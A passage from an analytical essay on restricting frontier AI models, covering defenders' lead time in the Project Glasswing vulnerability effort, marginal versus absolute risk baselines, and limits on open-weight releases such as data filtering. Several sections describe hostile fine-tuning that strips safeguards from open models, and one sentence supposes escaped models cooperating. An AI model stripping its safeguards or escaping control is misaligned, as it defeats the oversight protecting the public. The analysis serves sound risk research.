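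The table puts these times into the formula, with s at 0.9. The lags of 4 and 7 months come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders. It measured only cyber ability and warns against applying its result to other fields, so the biological rows show only what would follow if biology had a similar lag.

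| Defence | Lead time (D) | Harm avoided, 4-month lag | Harm avoided, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one reported software flaw | about half a month | 90% | 90% |
| Covid monitoring in sewage (US) | 8 months | 45% | 79% |
| Covid vaccines | 11 months | 33% | 57% |
| DNA screening rules (US) | 18 months | 20% | 35% |

The times for biological defenses may be optimistic, because governments built the vaccines and the monitoring in an emergency, with money and political will that they rarely commit in response to a forecast. Work on a vaccine against a specific virus also can't begin until someone knows what the virus is. Before an attack, a buffer allows only general preparation, such as building factories and developing vaccines against whole families of viruses. Researchers have worked on such vaccines for far longer than 11 months.

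### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this idea. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had a model as good. Anthropic said it had set aside $100 million in usage credits. Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed much the same approach in May 2025, and several organisations they named, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, became partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

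The partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with another Claude model.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those it had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent deserved the rating.

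The maintainers of these projects fixed the flaws much more slowly. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic has since published running totals for flaws of every severity that its models found. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

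| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported and not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports fixed doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month. At that pace they would need almost four more years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones came in. They will probably need less time than that, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some will turn out to be wrong or trivial. Even so, fixing the flaws in volunteer projects takes far longer than a lag of four to seven months.

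Companies that employ their own engineers did better. In three weeks, customers of a Claude security product fixed over 2,100 flaws, mostly in code that they owned. According to Hackaday, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools in general for the increase. For these firms, D seems short enough that a head start of a few months is valuable.

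The project's critics doubt that it achieved much. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic published too little detail to check its claims, though Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. The security company VulnCheck has followed the project most closely. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic reports a total of 629. Both numbers may be right, because the ledger covers only about a fifth of the findings and Anthropic's total includes fixes that maintainers made without announcing them, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the larger number.

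VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But attackers exploit very few flaws, whoever finds them. The US government's list of exploited flaws includes about 200 of the roughly 95,000 published in 2026, according to Hackaday. A flaw that maintainers fixed before anyone attacked it would also count as a success for the project.

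Anthropic had marked two findings as duplicates by 8 September and more than 1,600 by 2 November, which suggests that other people are finding the same flaws. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when the duplicates were recorded. But OpenSSH's developers have also reported seeing researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already reported. If honest researchers can do this without Mythos Preview, some attackers probably can too, and defenders' head start on those flaws is shorter than the lag between the models.

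These figures show that checking and fixing were the bottleneck, as Anthropic had expected from early on. They don't measure how much harm the limited release prevented, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with an open release in April.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access to a model is the smaller part of what defenders need, because hospitals, water utilities and ports often have too few security staff to use it. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to install the tools. They also say that a buffer delays the benefits of a new model, makes its developer's claims hard to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

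### A window that moves

Some defenders of restriction argue that the window never has to close. As long as developers keep restricting their newest models, they say, attackers who rely on open-weight models stay L months behind and defenders always have better tools. Toner has heard this argument, and her examples of it include using GPT-6 to defend against hackers with GPT-5 and using Claude 5's medical knowledge to develop vaccines against viruses designed with Claude 4. She thinks it can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of using a buffer well.

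The weakness of the argument is that the harm depends on the level of ability attackers have reached, however far they are behind the frontier. Suppose that open-weight models become good enough in month 7 to guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. In month 24 they may still trail the best closed models by seven months, but the novice still has a capable guide. The better closed models protect people only if someone has used them to build and deploy a defense, such as a vaccine or a monitoring system. In the formula's terms, each ability has its own window, and continued restriction opens windows for newer abilities but can't reopen one that has closed.

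A moving lead does more for computer security. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the balance could shift towards defenders if the best systems find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. Mozilla's 271 fixes are an example of this working. In the open-source backlog, the lead has helped much less with fixing flaws than with finding them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has made the boldest version of the argument. He tentatively suggested that a minor laboratory might in 2028 release an open-weight model as capable as the best model of February 2027. By then, he thought, vastly more capable closed systems would be in use throughout the economy and the military, and would probably detect a terrorist group using the open model to build a biological weapon. Even if the group succeeded, he thought, those systems could limit the damage.

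*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, replies that this relies on worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders will publicly defend and no country could impose alone. It also argues that the timing is wrong, since models already give some help with biological weapons and the superhuman defenders don't yet exist. The disagreement is largely about how far AI will shorten D. A lead of four months is plenty if advanced systems can develop and distribute a defence in weeks, but not if people still have to test a vaccine, pass a law or replace a firewall.

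Toner herself doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advances very fast. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." The formula shows one reason. Suppose two threats appear together, the lag for both is four months, and the same specialists need nine months to build a defence against each. They finish the first defence in month 9 and the second in month 18. A restriction that stops 90 per cent of misuse then avoids 40 per cent of the harm from the first threat but only 20 per cent from the second.

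She also worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers already have those models' weights, so they would gain the ability with no lag, and restricting closed models would not delay them.

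## The reply that rivals' releases are the wrong baseline

Toner accepts that open-weight models will catch up and asks what defenders can do before then. Other critics dispute the objection's use of rivals' releases as the baseline. They argue that a developer who measures risk against that baseline can nearly always cite a rival's release, and that the total danger can grow severalfold even if no single release seems to matter.

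### What each baseline hides

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they used a pre-AI baseline (a world without modern AI) or a post-AI one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency and adds that some developers also compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model.

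A single framework can mix the two. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* quotes, compares a model's help with "the baseline of tools available in 2021". Another clause of the framework lets the company adjust its safeguards to what other developers have released.

Using either baseline alone can mislead. In the earlier example, existing models had raised a group's yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 3 per cent, and a new one raised it to 3.2. An analyst who uses only the post-AI baseline misses that the risk has more than tripled, while one who uses only the pre-AI baseline may expect restricting the new model to remove the whole rise, when it can remove at most 0.2 percentage points.

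*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses past incidents and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then estimates how much the models add. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such starting point. All of that risk comes from AI, so the marginal risk over a pre-AI baseline equals the absolute risk.

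### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10 per cent, and each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year, the first release can take it to 1.1 per cent and the second to 1.21. After ten releases it is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59%

The tenth release adds about 0.24 percentage points and passes the same test as the first. If the baseline had stayed at the original 1 per cent, the second release would have failed.

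A new model could plausibly be 10 per cent better than existing ones without anyone stopping its release. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use a 10 per cent gain on one measure of ability, such as accuracy, as an example of a change that evaluators can detect but need not call significant. They want developers to treat such gains as a reason to test further, and they warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk.

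The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". The warning is somewhat more credible because these companies would benefit from a lenient baseline. But the Forum also sees problems with a fixed one. A company that kept 2023 as its baseline would take on burdens that less careful rivals avoid, and might not be able to continue without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. Even if every company kept that promise, the norm itself could still become less strict.

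A limit on how much each release can add to the risk also does nothing to limit how fast the total risk grows. Eight releases that each raise the risk by 9.1 per cent would all pass the 10 per cent test, yet together they would double it. The risk grows faster with more developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1 per cent a month, it more than triples in a year.

The example assumes that the increases persist and multiply. A closed model's contribution ends when its developer retires it, whereas an open-weight model's contribution remains. The example also assumes that developers allow some increase each time. A rule that allowed none would in principle keep the risk at the level of the most dangerous model available, but no test is precise enough to enforce it. The noise in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench-Science scores, for instance, would hide a small gain in research ability.

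### What a developer must establish

The fullest criticism of the practice comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing risk. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Both argued, roughly, that when a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, their own safeguards no longer reduce total risk by much.

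Williams and colleagues see the appeal of this, since safeguards take time and money, and a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for ones that make the world no safer. They also think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, and easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data. But they argue that a company can't easily know that its own safeguards have stopped mattering. It would have to establish three things.

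1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have only press releases and test results that exaggerate its ability or don't allow a fair comparison.

2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a model's answers don't reveal all of them. Two companies can also get the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

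3. Weakening one's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, which safeguards it can relax and by how much.

Mistakes on the first two points would tend to favour relaxing restrictions, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate a rival's model and underrate that model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect this kind of bias.

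Most of these difficulties shrink when the rival's model is open-weight. Anyone can download it and run the same tests on it as on their own model. They also don't have to guess at secret safeguards, since users can remove them. The third point then matters most.

### When the risk of misuse stays level

Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company could match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse. They assume that the company's model and the rival's are equally capable, and they say the list may be incomplete.

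| Condition | Why it may fail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's model | The model's dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge, and attackers may prefer a famous model to a more capable one | Questionable |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | Models differ in the computing power and skill they require, and moving from a closed model to an open one may be costly | Questionable |
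| Using both models gives attackers no extra help | Models have different strengths, so two together may do more than either alone | Unlikely |

A made-up case shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose 100 groups want help with the same dangerous task. Eighty know that an open-weight model could help, and 60 of those manage to run it. A restriction on an equally capable closed model still denies help to the other 40. Lifting it could raise the number of groups with help from 60 to 100, even though the two models score the same. The real proportions are unknown and would differ between state laboratories and amateurs. If nearly everyone who is dangerous can switch to an open-weight model, the objection still holds.

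The third condition fails for a different reason. An attacker might use an open-weight model for the requests that closed models refuse and a more capable closed model for everything else. Limiting the closed model's research ability could then matter even after the open model has matched the closed model's specialist knowledge, because the closed model would still be better at planning and diagnosing failures.

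Matching a rival's risk is harder to defend for accidents. Williams and colleagues give examples such as bad medical advice and help with suicide, where the harm probably grows with the number of people exposed, whatever other models exist. Loss of control is similar. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of causing it, a second independent one brings the total to nearly 2 per cent, and models that escaped might also cooperate. Limits on research ability mostly target misuse, so these cases are less directly relevant to them.

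### A standard that follows the least careful

Even perfect assessments could lower standards over time if companies measure themselves against competitors, because the least careful company sets the level for everyone. Suppose five developers each have safeguards that stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests. If one relaxes its safeguards to stop only 60 per cent, and the other four match it to avoid a commercial disadvantage, the share of dangerous requests getting through rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

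OpenAI's framework tried to prevent this by promising that the company would keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. That sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but the minimum changes whenever the rival's safeguards do. If the rival's model is open-weight, the minimum is zero for the abilities that model has.

Standards can also slip without a race. If several companies each lower their standards by a small, defensible amount, the total risk rises without any one event that would make someone object. Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heating water, and think it plausible as long as no regulator monitors the total risk.

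Williams and colleagues use asbestos to show why "the others would have done it anyway" may be a poor defence. In their example, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine. To prevent the illness, four of the five would have had to protect their workers. Some courts still hold each company liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without that company's conduct. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face similar claims, especially if they recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and later weakened them, though the paper doesn't offer a full legal analysis.

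The analogy fits closed models well, since each developer, like each mine operator, could have acted differently. It fits less well when a single source of exposure is enough to cause harm and nobody can remove it.

### The case against marginal risk itself

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects rivals' conduct as a baseline altogether when lives are at stake. He imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless. In his view, "other people are doing it too" rarely excuses putting everyone in danger, and using it as an official standard discourages the cooperation that could reduce the danger.

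The moral point is strong, but the analogy shows less about marginal risk than it seems to. Two careless laboratories leak independently. If one has about an 11 per cent chance of causing a pandemic over a year, the two together have about 21 per cent. The second therefore adds almost as much risk as the first, and a marginal analysis would also count against it. A second source of the same help for a weapon maker adds little risk if it only replaces the first. People in biosecurity have sometimes reasoned this way. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already handle a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low, though those laboratories work under strict regulation that AI developers don't have.

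Krueger also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the danger must be large. One reader replied with a model of three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe by then. The first to succeed decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 72 per cent with one developer, 86.4 per cent with two and 89.3 per cent with three, so the third adds less than three points. Krueger accepted the correction, but the model also supports his wider complaint. Any one of the three could say that leaving would barely reduce the risk, yet if all three stopped, the entire risk would disappear. Marginal risk measures the effect of one company's decision while the others carry on, so it doesn't show what they could achieve together.

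*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a company can't sensibly be held responsible for every attack in the world. It adds that people should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. The same caution applies to the ratchet, where a 10 per cent step adds little when the risk is small but more with each turn.

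Other industries set limits on total risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, to match the risks people normally accept in daily life. He proposed it during an arms race with the Soviet Union. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let society decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision, using talk of a race with China to justify lower standards.

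Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that compares new systems with existing ones, but requires them to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. AI developers who compare their models with the weakest rival's do the opposite. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new model is added to those already in use.

An absolute limit would avoid the ratchet, but Starr's approach would be difficult to apply to AI. Estimates of the total risk from AI are still rough, and a limit on the total has to be divided among developers in several countries, with no single regulator controlling them all. Khlaaf and Myers West are also sceptical of the capability tests on which developers base their restrictions, so their argument doesn't support those restrictions.

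### Open and closed developers citing each other

The comparison becomes circular when open-weight and closed developers use each other as the baseline. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models compares a planned release with existing tools and closed models. If the new model only repeats abilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere", they judge its added risk minimal. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft in turn counted available open-weight models when judging how much a new Microsoft model would add.

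Meta's framework shows how one company can contribute to the loop. Under it, Meta assessed whether a model made possible something that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not, and weighed a release's benefits as well as its risks. Williams and colleagues point out that weighing benefits may incline Meta to release models with lighter safeguards. Other companies that measure their risk against Meta's models could then lighten their own safeguards.

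Suppose a closed developer has a model that could guide a group through a dangerous procedure, and blocks every request for that help. An open developer trains a model with the same ability and publishes the weights, judging the added risk to be small because a closed model can already do the task. The closed developer then lifts its restriction because anyone can now download the ability. Each developer relied on a true fact about the other's model and counted its own contribution as close to zero, but together their decisions gave everyone an ability that nobody outside the closed company previously had.

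The mistake is in the first step, where the open developer treats a closed model's abilities as help that people can get, even when working safeguards block that help. Developers would avoid this mistake if they strictly applied Tse and colleagues' phrase "cheap and accessible", because restricted abilities are neither. But the framework also sets the level of scrutiny by comparing a model's capability with the closed frontier. Models above the frontier get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those level with it get standard evaluation, and those well below it need only simplified checks and self-governance.

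Every advance at the closed frontier raises the level of ability that counts as "well below" it, so an open-weight model could be the first to give unrestricted help with a dangerous task and still qualify for the lightest checks if closed models were far enough ahead. Tse and colleagues do warn that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm a model will cause later, and they say that most current evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

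### Rivals that can change course and weights that cannot come back

The loop treats open and closed rivals alike, but Raman and colleagues point out that only closed ones can reverse a release. Anthropic changed the baseline for everyone else when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers in June 2026.

This reply is the best answer to the objection's use of rivals, and it makes the post-AI baseline depend on whether the rival is closed or open-weight. A closed rival with weak safeguards can still strengthen them. A developer that treats those weak safeguards as permanent and relaxes its own makes it harder for anyone to tighten theirs again, so a handful of companies are choosing the baseline together. If the rival is an open-weight model already in circulation, no company can restore its safeguards, and the baseline is fixed.

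European rules seem to reflect part of this distinction. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare itself with open models when deciding how well to secure its own models, but it is less clear whether the company may do the same for its safety measures. Treating the two differently makes sense, because guarding weights against theft achieves little if equally capable weights are public, while refusals and monitoring may still stop people who never switch to an open model.

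The reply concedes a good deal to the objection when an ability has already spread, because choosing a pre-AI baseline doesn't take the open-weight model away from an attacker who has it. Restricting an equally capable closed model then helps only to the extent that attackers don't know about the open one, can't run it, or gain from using both. Raman and colleagues would resist even this use of the post-AI baseline. They think a new frontier model shouldn't be compared with every available model, because models without adequate safeguards are already widespread and almost anything would look acceptable beside them. That is a good reason to distrust the comparison as a test of whether the total risk is tolerable, but we still need it to tell whether a particular restriction stops anyone.

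Open developers have a weaker claim than closed ones to a post-AI baseline, because their releases make it permanent. Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope" when a developer judges a new open-weight release against its own previous one. In the ratchet example, closed developers could in principle undo some of the ten steps, but an open developer can't undo any.

The distinction also matters in the months before an open-weight copy exists. The objection often relies on a copy that people expect soon, but that expectation is a forecast of what companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot will choose to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. The forecast can also be wrong. Moonshot cut the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a closed developer that had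 lifted its cyber restrictions in expectation of a full-strength release would have given attackers help that the open model did not.

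## The reply that open-weight releases should be limited too

If a restriction on a closed model stops working once an equally capable open-weight model appears, one response is to drop the restriction and another is to limit the open-weight model too. People who favor the second response accept most of the objection's claims about how abilities spread, but they want to close the gap that open releases leave in the restrictions, or at least narrow it. Their proposals range from an international ban on publishing certain weights to training methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before its release.

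### A ban on publishing certain weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the nonproliferation plan that Toner rejected. The plan borrows from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where governments watch the essential ingredients. For AI, the essential ingredient is advanced chips. Sellers would need a licence recording each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that chips were where their owners had declared them. Software built into a chip could switch it off if it entered an unauthorised country. As evidence that controlling chips limits ability, the paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

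Chip controls affect who can train a powerful model much more than who can use one, because running a finished model takes far less computing power. To limit the release of weights, they propose an international agreement that would prohibit publishing models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention. They think publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because publication would also give them to terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon.

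This ban would affect very few open-weight models, so it is easier to defend than a general limit on openness. But it depends on a specialist ability that evaluators can test for. A ban based on expert virology would miss a model that knows little about viruses but is very good at working out why experiments fail. If the ban were based on general research ability instead, it would cover models that chemists, engineers and drug developers want to use, and few governments seem likely to agree to that.

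### Delays, tiers and tests

Milder proposals set conditions for publishing weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest a tiered approach in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show that the risks are under control. They complain that one company can do minimal evaluation and then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their example is Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

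The most detailed version of this reply is the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because an open release reaches everyone at once, from casual users to well-funded teams.

They also want developers to test what an attacker could make from the weights, as well as the model they plan to publish. Before release, the developer would fine-tune its own model for misuse, edit its weights and measure how dangerous the worst version is. OpenAI researchers did something similar in 2025, when they adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with existing open and closed models.

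The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, even uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions of the model would pose an acceptable risk, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, or offers it to vetted researchers or through a hosted service while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. After any material change, such as new training data or new tools for the model to use, the developer repeats the affected tests.

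Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing its dual-use risks. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. In October, Epoch AI used the model to write working attacks on Firefox, so the staged release had delayed access to this ability without removing it. Z.ai decided for itself how long to wait and when the model was safe enough. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

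Even so, a delay can help if everyone observes it. In the earlier example, restricting a closed model avoided 20 per cent of the harm when open models lagged by 4 months and the defence took 18 months. If all open developers waited another six months before publishing, the lag would be 10 months and the restriction would avoid 50 per cent. But honest users of open models would have to wait those six months too, and a single developer who published early would undo most of the gain.

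### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Testing a model or delaying its release leaves the ability in the model, while filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. A language model gets most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer can screen that text beforehand and remove material on, say, dangerous pathogens. Someone who downloads the model can still remove its refusals, but that doesn't supply the knowledge that was filtered out.

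O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. Safeguards added after pretraining had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is a small update to the weights. The team instead filtered text on dual-use topics out of the training data, using a multi-stage process that included a list of blocked terms and took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model was ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added later. According to Tse and colleagues, such filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

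The filtering did remove many harmless documents, as Casper and colleagues point out. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes good text. Token-level filtering is meant to reduce this waste by screening individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) mixed training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting text about medicine, their stand-in for an unwanted subject. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers to see how much text it needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At one billion parameters, it needed more than 20 times as much as a model trained only on filtered text. This figure can't be multiplied by the tenfold gain in the earlier experiment, because the two teams used different models, subjects and measures.

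All of these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a study of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models. That is encouraging, but Casper and colleagues report that filtering did not work in gpt-oss, OpenAI's much larger open-weight model, and suggest that the details of the method matter a lot.

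Developers of specialist biological models already filter their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

A newer method would spare developers from choosing between a filtered model and a full one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that concentrates knowledge of a chosen subject in certain parameters, which the developer can then delete. One training run gives two models, one with the sensitive knowledge for trusted users and one without it. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so Anthropic couldn't publish Fable's without releasing Mythos too. With two separate sets of weights, a developer could publish the safer one. But the researchers tested the method only by removing knowledge of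 Spanish or of the biology in Wikipedia, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

### Whether filtering can limit research ability

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data seems to work best on whole scientific fields. It has worked poorly on narrow topics and on general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and nobody yet knows how well it works when a harmful skill is closely tied to a useful one. General research ability is an extreme case of such a tie. A model learns to diagnose a failed experiment from biology textbooks, statistics courses, code and ordinary scientific papers, and no blocklist can separate out the part that would help a weapon maker.

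The DETER experiment shows the drawback of removing a whole field of knowledge from a model. The experiment counts as a success because the model knows little medicine and is hard to teach more. Medicine was a convenient test case, but a developer who removed biology to keep a model from helping with weapons would also make it useless to biologists.

A developer could instead filter only the hazardous details and leave the general skill alone, but a user could then supply those details. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts the same weakness for its own method. A model that is good at research will probably also be good at applying papers it has just read, so filtering may protect least in the models whose research ability causes the most concern. Filtering would still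 help where the hazardous details are hard to find, because an attacker would have to find them before putting them in the prompt.

Dangerous abilities might also emerge from training on harmless text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and the protein designs from OpenAI's general-purpose models are a reason to take it seriously. Leaving viral proteins out of a specialist model's training data may achieve less once general models can do some of the same work.

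The remaining ways to weaken research ability make the model worse for everyone. Moonshot weakened hacking ability this way in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic did the same to a few AI development skills in Fable 5.2. Doing it across the sciences would mean publishing a deliberately poor research assistant, which few developers would want to train. For general research ability, limiting open releases therefore mostly means delaying the weights or keeping them private.

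### The case for leaving open releases alone

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restricting open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. The number soon passed 70 and reached more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text.

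The signatories argue that open-weight models let small companies, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying top prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition lowers prices. The companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they say defenders need models as good as the attackers' models. They say relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while outside researchers can inspect an open model and find its flaws. They want the government to fund computing power and shared testing tools, and warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

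Many of these companies sell chips, cloud services or products built on open-weight models, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their security argument is about hacking, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and they don't discuss biological weapons.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against such limits in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A rule against publishing weights would do at least the first two. They say such a rule would need ever stricter enforcement, because other countries can match frontier models within months. Governments would have to license releases, and perhaps control access to closed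 models and the movement of researchers. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium.

They also describe earlier attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

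Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience through defensive measures much like those Toner suggests. They warn that if nonproliferation is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. They admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is bad at this. Their criticism applies to governments more than to companies, because a developer that limits its own model isn't using state power. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

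AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to the softer practice of publishing only models that trail the best closed ones. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model. The essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential technology from a few firms. It notes that developers had already shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Its author wants governments to allow powerful open models unless they have strong evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

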